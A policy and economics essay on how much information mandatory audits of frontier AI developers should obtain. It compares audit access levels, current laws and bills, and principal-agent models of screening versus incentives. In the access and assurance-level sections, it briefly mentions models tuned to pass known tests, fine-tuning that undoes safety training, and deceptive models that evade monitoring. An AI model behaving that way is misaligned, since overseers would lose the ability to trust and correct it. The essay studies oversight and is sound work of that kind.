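# How Much Information Mandatory Audits of Frontier AI Developers Should Obtain: Screening Versus Incentives

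## What an audit of an AI developer can look at, and why regulators want one

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, someone outside the company checks its safety claims and practices using information that the public does not have. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Until now, these companies have mostly chosen when to invite outside checks and negotiated the terms themselves. Governments are starting to set some of those terms. In September 2026, California enacted rules on who may audit AI companies, although no company there needs an audit to do business, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

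A regulator that requires audits has to decide which systems, documents and staff the auditor will have access to, and how often, before anyone knows what the audit will find. The developer will know these rules when it decides how careful to be, so the regulator cannot simply ask for as much as possible and sort through it later.

### Audits, evaluations and public reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power behind a model. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit, as the paper defines it, includes both and relies on deep access to non-public information.

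Most outside checks so far have been narrower than audits. In a model evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and record how it does. An audit may include such tests, but the auditor also asks whether the tested model is the one the company put into service, who approved the release, and whether they followed the company's own procedure. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a correct test result can mislead about the company as a whole. The company may have good control over its flagship product but not over an internal research model with wider permissions. An engineer may loosen a filter the week after the test. The company may also guard its public service well but poorly protect the files that contain the model, so a thief could get the model without any of the safeguards.

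Public reporting also differs from an audit in that the company chooses what to publish. It has good reason to withhold some information, since a full description of a safeguard would help people who want to break it. Much of the other unpublished information takes expertise to understand. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

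Companies can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. Such a unit may well see more than any outsider, but Brundage and colleagues consider it too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Here, "audit" refers only to external audits.

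### The parts of depth

The depth of an audit is how much information it obtains, meaning which systems, documents and people it reaches, in what detail and how often. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted the usual vocabulary for this from software testing.

With black-box access, an auditor types inputs into the model and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and fine-tune it (train it a little further). Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues added outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the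 model, such as source code, training data, documentation, and the results of internal tests.

Each kind of access permits different work. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor must guess which ones matter, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. Outside-the-box material lets an auditor trace a fault to a dataset or a decision, which white-box access alone does not allow, because a model's weights don't record events such as a skipped review.

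In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access but often do not need full access to the development process. They note that query results clearly come from the system being tested, that the same test works on differently built systems, and that it costs little enough to repeat often. They concede that auditors cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Their argument is strongest where an authority must check many systems, such as the hiring tools covered by the New York City law they study. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a test that scales to thousands of systems is less useful here, and much of what a safety regulator wants to know concerns intentions and practices.

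An audit's depth also depends on how long it lasts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed. Outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other assessments run past twenty working days. Frequency also matters because what auditors examine keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, starting a new review at each major release or incident, and using automatic monitoring for settings that change daily.

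Audits also differ in who receives the results. The auditor may see documents that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator may receive a report that the public never sees. Disclosure to the regulator means giving information in confidence to officials or auditors, while publication means releasing findings to the public, investors or customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

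The arrangements OpenAI announced in November 2026 with four outside research groups show that an audit can have broad access to files but limited access to staff. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, goes far beyond querying models and includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, may speak only with staff whom OpenAI selects, and that OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security or intellectual property. Apollo has four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay confined to one family of internal tests. The terms quoted by the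 blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow OpenAI to request the redaction of confidential evidence from what is published, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these parts into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What can still escape |
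|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; the company's written statements; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
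| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision the auditor asks about; internal messages on safety | Deception that reaches the monitoring system itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all computing infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice; several independent teams at work | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

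The important change comes at AAL-3, where the auditor starts trying to catch lies as well as mistakes and sloppiness. Up to AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying. Only AAL-4 would satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be achievable within months, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1, and that the few with the most advanced systems move up to AAL-2 soon.

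The scale is a proposal, and some of the people who wrote it work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including Apollo Research and METR. Each higher level also increases access, duration and the auditor's required independence together. A regulator might prefer to set these separately and to choose what access to require, such as access to every release decision but not to model weights. The scheme of Charnock and colleagues suits that choice better because it treats model access, information and time separately, though it covers only tests for dangerous capabilities.

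Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, an AAL-2 audit a million or more, and higher levels several million a year. Longer audits also take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and Gomez and colleagues expect more frequent audits to cause more friction with development teams. Secrets can also leak through auditors. An auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get around them, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards already common in other industries can probably contain these risks.

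### Screening and incentives

A regulator can use the information from an audit in two ways. One is screening, which means telling risky developers from safe ones and treating them differently. Someone who pays a mechanic to inspect a used car before buying it is screening. The inspection lets the buyer walk away from a bad car but does not improve the car itself. The mechanic is looking for the car's hidden condition. A developer's equivalent is its type, an underlying riskiness that the company cannot change quickly and may not know itself. A company whose training methods tend to produce deceptive models has a risky type, however hard its staff work this month.

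The other use of an audit is to change behaviour. A restaurant owner who expects a hygiene inspector cleans the fridges beforehand, so the inspection improves hygiene even if the inspector finds nothing. For an AI developer, taking care means making a costly effort that lowers the chance of harm but is hard for outsiders to see, such as testing for longer or postponing a launch. The incentive effect of an audit is the change in care caused by what the developer expects the regulator to learn and do.

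The same information usually serves both purposes. The inspector can use logs of fridge temperatures to identify kitchens to close or visit more often, and an owner who knows the inspector will read the log has a reason to keep the fridge cold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents (2026)* studies the same overlap in welfare claims, where an agency can check only some applicants, and applicants consider the checks they expect when deciding whether to misstate their savings. In an AI company, the equivalent might be the record of release decisions that an AAL-2 auditor reads. It helps a regulator identify a company that ignores its own safety procedure, and it gives managers a reason to follow the procedure next time.

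The same record may not distinguish type from care. A fridge may be warm because the cook is lazy or because the wiring is old. A fine may make the cook more careful, but old wiring needs replacing, and perhaps the kitchen should stay shut until that is done.

Writers on AI audits make both arguments, but they offer more support for screening. On screening, Brundage and colleagues warn of a market in which careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims more cheaply, so that customers cannot tell them apart. Tests by the British and American government AI institutes have also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. On incentives, Brundage and colleagues write that the prospect of review "may" encourage earlier investment in safeguards. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research reasons that a laboratory might be more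 cautious if it expects an audit and consequences for failing it. Both conjectures are plausible, but neither work measured whether developers behave this way.

A little arithmetic makes the conjecture more exact. Let care cost the developer an amount *k*, and let *F* be the penalty after a bad audit. A careless developer receives that penalty with probability *p*, and a careful one, through an auditor's error, with probability *q*. Care is then worth its cost when

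(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that care costs a developer $4 million and the penalty is $100 million. If a shallow audit catches a careless developer 3 per cent of the time and wrongly condemns a careful one 1 per cent of the time, care saves the developer an expected $2 million, which is less than it costs. If a deeper audit catches a careless developer 12 per cent of the time, with the same rate of wrongful condemnation, care saves an expected $11 million and is worth the expense. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, which would lower *q* and strengthen the incentive further.

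The calculation assumes that the penalty, *F*, is greater than zero. If it is zero, an audit of any depth gives the developer no reason to take care, though it may still inform the regulator. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools.

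Even when the law sets a penalty, *F* and *p* may change as the audit deepens. A regulator who knows more about a developer may later prefer to punish it less, which lowers the expected penalty. A developer that must hand over whatever it learns about its own models may also investigate them less, leaving the auditor less to find.

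## How deep current laws and proposals go

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to write and publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A developer counts as large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement.

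The table compares the Illinois Act with the other main laws, a bill in Congress (the FRONTIER Act) and a voluntary pledge (the White House Accord). Some of them rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to audit AI developers. "Safety plan" means the developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the American laws call a frontier AI framework.

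| Rule | Is an audit compulsory? | What the auditor can see | Standard | Who sees the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The Act and the developer's own safety plan | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, later $3 million, per violation |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | No | No auditor | The developer's own safety plan | No audit report; the public sees plans, the state receives incident reports | State can seek fines for breaches |
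| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Left to the contract | State law and the client's internal safety standards | The client; auditors keep reports for ten years | Audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No yearly audit; Commission can investigate | Documents, the model and source code, if the Commission asks | The Act's duties on general-purpose models | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
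| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit (bill) | Yes, yearly | Materials, records, staff and systems | The developer's own plan, with federal minimums | Public with redactions; officials' access unclear | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment (bill) | Yes, a report at least every six months | The same, unredacted | "Acceptable" reduction of catastrophic risk | Commerce Department in full; public with redactions | Recommended corrections; emergency order if danger is imminent |
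| White House Accord (pledge) | Voluntary | Not specified | Controls work "as intended" | A committee of the company's board | The board oversees repairs |

### Which developers need an audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require safety plans and incident reports, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog" to the Illinois audit in either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states otherwise use the same template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify the claims. Without audits, those bodies depend heavily on documents that the companies wrote, and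 Ziosi concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

Two California laws govern who may audit AI companies. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register first with the Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for the higher status of independent verification organization (IVO). Days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws, his Executive Order N-9-26 moved some deadlines up to 2027. The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to recommend whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and verify their safety plans. Other states are at earlier stages. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has a legislative commission studying how to license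 IVOs, and Connecticut has a pilot program that may approve up to five.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws, because under all of them developers assess and disclose their own risks. But Article 91 of the Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to routine outside testing. Signatories commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

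The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create two layers of audit. A developer that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need ongoing assessment by a federally licensed IVO. The bill leaves open whether the IVO's staff would work in the developer's offices.

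Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. OpenAI endorsed its audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The main dispute has been over state laws. The original text would have barred states from adding new obligations on audits and other matters. An outline that Trahan released on November 19 would allow stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that no revised text has followed. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the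 House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A federal audit requirement has support in both parties, but its final form is hard to predict.

The White House has preferred a pledge. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in which each company promised, among other steps, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". A White House statement of December 3, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), added dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by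 December 31, 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, so an auditor may start work a month before the standards exist.

### What the auditor gets to see

Illinois law gives an auditor the right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. Developers may protect their secrets by restricting the auditor's notes, forbidding copies or making the auditor read documents on the premises. The access clause covers materials and does not mention staff or computer systems. If a release record lacked the safety lead's approval, the auditor would have no express right to interview the safety lead or run tests on the model. The auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the developer could disagree.

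The Act names no official to settle such a disagreement. Refusing access is not a separate offence, though the Attorney General could argue that an audit without proper access does not meet the Act's requirements. The auditor's report must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, which will give readers some warning of a shallow audit. The Act's wording could fit a few weeks of reading or several months of sampling logs and interviewing staff, so it does not settle which level an audit would reach on the assurance scale of Brundage and colleagues.

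The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is more specific. Both of its audits extend to records, personnel and systems. For the IVO assessment, the developer's security rules must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must report any important limit on what it could examine. A developer that refused the IVO access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not specify whether an IVO must examine a model's weights or fine-tune it. The bill's overseer of IVOs, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for assessments and approve each IVO's proposed methods. Officials could therefore require deeper audits later without a new law.

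The EU Act goes further on technical access, since the Commission can request access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code. But the Commission may never use this power against a particular developer. In California and under the White House Accord, access depends on what the developer and its auditor agree to.

### The standard an auditor applies

However much information auditors obtain, they need a standard to judge it against. In Illinois, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, the most important of which is to follow its own safety plan. The Act lists ten subjects that a plan must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally, but the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards.

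Auditing a developer against its own plan gives it a reason to promise less. If the plan commits the developer to test every new model for help with biological weapons, an auditor who finds an untested model will report a deviation. If the plan says the developer will test "where appropriate", the auditor may find that the same conduct complies fully. A deeper audit is more likely to uncover a broken promise, so it makes an ambitious promise riskier. The Act discourages a developer from quietly weakening its plan, because it must publish any material change and justify it within 30 days, but the Act does not stop a developer from writing a modest plan at the start.

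The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety plans. Its IVOs would also judge whether the plan and the developer's practices are good enough, which a compliance auditor would not. The plan and practices would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House bill defines as reducing risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This would be hard for an auditor to judge. Two models could pose the same danger, and one could pass because it is more useful in medical research. The IVO would learn little about the value of that research from months of inspecting safeguards.

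The Accord sets a looser test. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has outside auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", so a filter could pass even if it is too weak.

Auditors also lack a settled professional standard. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Transparency Coalition recognises only one generally accepted framework for AI risk management, a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Financial auditors have detailed rules on how many transactions to sample and what counts as adequate evidence. Until AI auditors have similar rules, two competent firms could do very different amounts of work under the same law.

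### Who reads the report

The full Illinois audit report stays with the developer. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it explains what kind of information it removed and why. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

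This is a serious weakness for screening. Suppose two developers each publish a report that discloses a weakness in their security controls but withholds the details. One left a test server exposed for a day, while the other cannot tell who has copied its model weights. The auditors know the difference, but officials might not. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to obtain unredacted reports sometimes, because it exempted any in their hands from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could get them through a lawsuit or from a whistleblower, whom the Act protects. They will also receive the developer's own summary of risks from models in internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

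The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials much more. An IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news or press for changes before officials saw it. Officials could see the full report and its supporting evidence on request, and could review redactions in the public version that they thought excessive. An IVO that learned something that overturned an earlier favourable finding would have seven days to report it. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is inconsistent about the simpler compliance audit. One clause gives officials a redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

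Under the Accord, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The text that The Western Journal quotes includes no promise to send anything to the government or the public.

### What a bad finding leads to

The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to follow one's own safety plan, so an audit that finds a serious deviation could provide the evidence for a case. But these fines are small for the companies covered, since a developer just over the Act's revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every eighteen hours. By the inequality in the previous section, avoiding a single first fine would justify spending at most $1 million on extra care, even if the audit caught every careless developer and never accused a careful one. Several violations could multiply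 the fines, and bad publicity may cost more than the fines do. The Act bars members of the public from suing over violations. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law does too, while California's has no comparable clause.

The FRONTIER Act's fines grow the longer a violation lasts. A developer that broke its safety plan for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, the penalty in the previous section's worked example. The largest companies would also have 14 days to explain how they planned to carry out their IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. But the U.S. House of Representatives bill limits its IVO-related fines to procedural failures, such as refusing access, missing a report or misleading officials. It sets no fine for having safeguards that an IVO considers inadequate, or for declining to improve them.

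Its strongest response is for emergencies. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the IVO found a dangerous weakness that did not yet pose an imminent risk, it could report the weakness and recommend a fix, but the developer might not have to adopt the fix unless later regulations required it.

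The EU AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it.

Under California's SB 813, if someone sues a company for harm caused by its AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq finds the meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. An earlier version of the bill, described in LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited private body's standards. The enacted wording gives developers some reason to buy a deep audit, since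 a court may give more weight to thorough work, but it might also tempt them to buy the cheapest one that a judge will accept.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that falsely claimed to follow the Accord might still face a case, though for the false claim rather than for its poor safeguards.

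### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer picks and pays the auditor in Illinois, under the FRONTIER Act and under the Accord. LawAI considers this the main flaw in the IVO model. An IVO that gives a developer an unfavourable report may lose next year's fee to a more lenient rival. If developers compare IVOs before hiring one, a reputation for strictness could keep clients away even if no developer asks for a favourable report. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) also finds that the FRONTIER Act falls short of "truly independent verification".

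The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the state licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has argued for a related scheme. According to LawAI's summary, supporters of private verification argue that officials understand the technology less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas competing verifiers would have to keep their methods current. Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation, takes no corporate money, which addresses concerns about its own motives, but the verifiers would still need paying clients.

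Lawmakers have tried to reduce the conflict of interest. The Illinois General Assembly barred auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and barred payments that depend on the audit's result. Auditors still have a reason to please developers, who may hire them again. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO that hid a flaw to keep one client would therefore risk its whole business. It could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate cure, which the developer then ignored.

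The threat works only if someone discovers the flaw. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the bill's wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. Regular checks would make a lenient report much riskier. But the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. IVOs may need some protection before they will take the job, since the damages could bankrupt any auditing firm. But the protection in this bill means that an IVO could do careless work and owe the victims nothing.

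The Transparency Coalition puts more faith in reputation. It points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud emerged. The collapse shows that a failed audit can ruin an auditor, but the example is also evidence against relying on reputation, because Andersen had a great reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway.

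LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Each developer would still choose and pay the company that examined it, but that company would be an insurer, which would have to pay for the harm if it missed a danger. The insurer would therefore have reason to inspect carefully and to charge riskier developers more, which would screen developers by risk. A discount for better safeguards would reward care. The insurer could also demand whatever access it thought worth the expense, so the law would not have to specify the depth of an audit.

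Insurance works better for common, limited losses than for catastrophes. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $10 billion in damage, the insurer pays only a tenth of the cost, so it will underinvest in preventing the rest. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base premiums on. Unless the law required insurers to report what they learned, a regulator deciding whether to stop a model might know no more than before. Insurance could still work alongside audits, with insurers checking for ordinary losses while regulators concentrate on extreme ones.

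A regulator could also choose the auditor and pay it from fees on developers. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already charge developers for administrative costs, so there would be a way to collect the money. Developers could then no longer replace a strict auditor, but officials would need the expertise to choose a good one. Politics could also influence their choice. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials have distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their perceived ideological leanings.

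### Screening, incentives and the auditor's contract

The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments are the clearest attempt at screening. Officials would receive detailed findings on each of the largest developers, and could order a further review of any that concerned them or halt a model in an emergency. The Commission's investigative powers also suit screening, since it can examine one provider closely and restrict its model without doing the same to every other provider. But the Commission first needs a reason to suspect that provider, and it may have little evidence besides the company's own reports.

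Illinois relies mainly on incentives. A developer knows that an auditor will come every year, that a redacted report will become public and that a broken promise may lead to a fine. Officials will probably learn too little from the redacted reports to rank developers by risk. California's SB 813 also creates an incentive by making audits useful to companies that expect lawsuits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers a reason to keep their published promises, but without an auditor, a breach may go unnoticed unless it causes an incident or an employee reports it.

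The White House Accord and California's voluntary audits leave the depth of the audit almost entirely to the contract between the developer and its auditor. Illinois sets how often the audit happens and what the report must cover, but the contract will still largely determine how many weeks the auditor stays, how many records it samples and whether it tests any model.

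## Theory: why a regulator who knows more may deter less

Deciding how much a regulator should learn about the companies it oversees is a version of the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied since the 1970s. In this problem, one party (the principal) wants another (the agent) to make an effort that the principal cannot see. Here the regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the effort is care. Some models imply that a regulator should want all the information it can get, while others imply that it may do better with less. The models differ mainly in what they assume about commitment, which is the regulator's ability to carry out an announced penalty or decision rule when it would later prefer not to.

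### When more information always helps

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the classic argument for more information. In his model, a principal and an agent sign a contract before the agent chooses how hard to work. The result depends on both effort and luck. The principal sees only the result, so the contract has to reward good results and punish bad ones, which exposes the agent to bad luck. The agent wants compensation for bearing that risk.

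Now suppose both sides can also observe a second signal, such as an inspector's report. Let *x* be the result, *y* the signal and *a* the agent's effort. Holmstrom proved that the signal is worthless only if the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two parts,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*),

which means that someone who already knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. In every other case, the two sides can write a better contract by using the signal, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect. They can let the agent's pay depend on it very slightly, which adds almost no risk but still rewards effort. Holmstrom concludes that "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides.

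His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine may stop because of a part he maintains or a part he cannot control. If nobody can tell which part failed, he is partly blamed in both cases. If the owner can tell, the contract can pay him more when the cause was outside his control, and the owner can get the same effort at lower cost. An incident at an AI company might likewise follow from a skipped test or from a customer's stolen password. An auditor who reads the release records can tell which, so a deep audit can improve incentives even when it finds excuses for the company.

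Holmstrom's result does not show how much a signal is worth, and a deep audit costs money. He suggests cheaper arrangements, such as investigating only after a bad result or checking at random. With a precise signal and very high penalties, even rare checks would be enough. He also warns that a contract limited to a few simple forms may be unable to use an informative signal. A cap on fines, like the one in Illinois, is such a limit.

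Later work has mostly confirmed the principle. Holmstrom's proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that compares only slightly different levels of effort, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) provides a condition that does not need the shortcut. Harris and Raviv (1979) found an exception. Monitoring brings no gain if the agent is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can bear the full consequences of its actions. For a developer, that would mean paying for all the harm it causes, and a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe. The exception therefore does little to weaken the case for auditing AI developers.

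Holmstrom's contract is binding, though. Once the result and the signal are in, the principal pays or punishes exactly as agreed.

### A threat the regulator no longer wants to carry out

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer 1995) examined what happens without that guarantee and showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken incentives by making the principal's threats harder to believe. In Crémer's model, as Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) describe it in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, a worker chooses how hard to work in each of two periods, and in between the employer can find out how able the worker is. An employer who does not know the worker's ability will take a poor first result as a sign of low ability and dismiss the worker, but one who knows that the worker is able has no reason to do so, since the poor result was bad luck or laziness and a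 replacement may be less able. The worker can foresee this and so has less reason to work hard in the first period.

A regulator that licenses AI developers could face the same problem. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Crémer's paper. Half of developers are good and half are bad, and no developer knows which it is. A good developer has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first period without an incident if it takes care, and a 0.5 chance if it does not. A bad developer has a 0.3 chance either way. Taking care costs a developer 15, and having its licence renewed for a second period is worth 100 to it. If the regulator refuses renewal, a replacement developer takes over, with a 0.5 chance of being good. No developer takes care in the second period, because there is no further renewal to earn.

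Suppose first that the regulator learns from a shallow audit only whether an incident occurred. Good developers have fewer incidents, so the regulator renews the licence after a clean period and refuses after an incident. Averaged over the two types, care raises the chance of a clean period from 0.40 to 0.60. This increase is worth 0.20 × 100 = 20 to the developer and care costs 15, so developers take care. The regulator also gets somewhat better developers. In the second period, the licence holder is good with probability 0.65, and the chance of no incident is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.43.

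If a deep audit reveals the developer's type, the regulator renews every good developer and replaces every bad one. It ignores incidents because they add nothing to what it knows. Care no longer affects renewal, so no developer takes care, and the chance of a clean first period falls by 0.20, to 0.40. Screening improves, and the second-period licence holder is good with probability 0.75, but the chance of a clean second period rises by only 0.02, to 0.45. The deep audit is therefore the better choice only if the second period matters more than ten times as much as the first.

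| What the regulator sees and can commit to | Do developers take care? | No incident, period one | No incident, period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents only; no commitment | Yes | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Type and incidents; no commitment | No | 0.40 | 0.45 |
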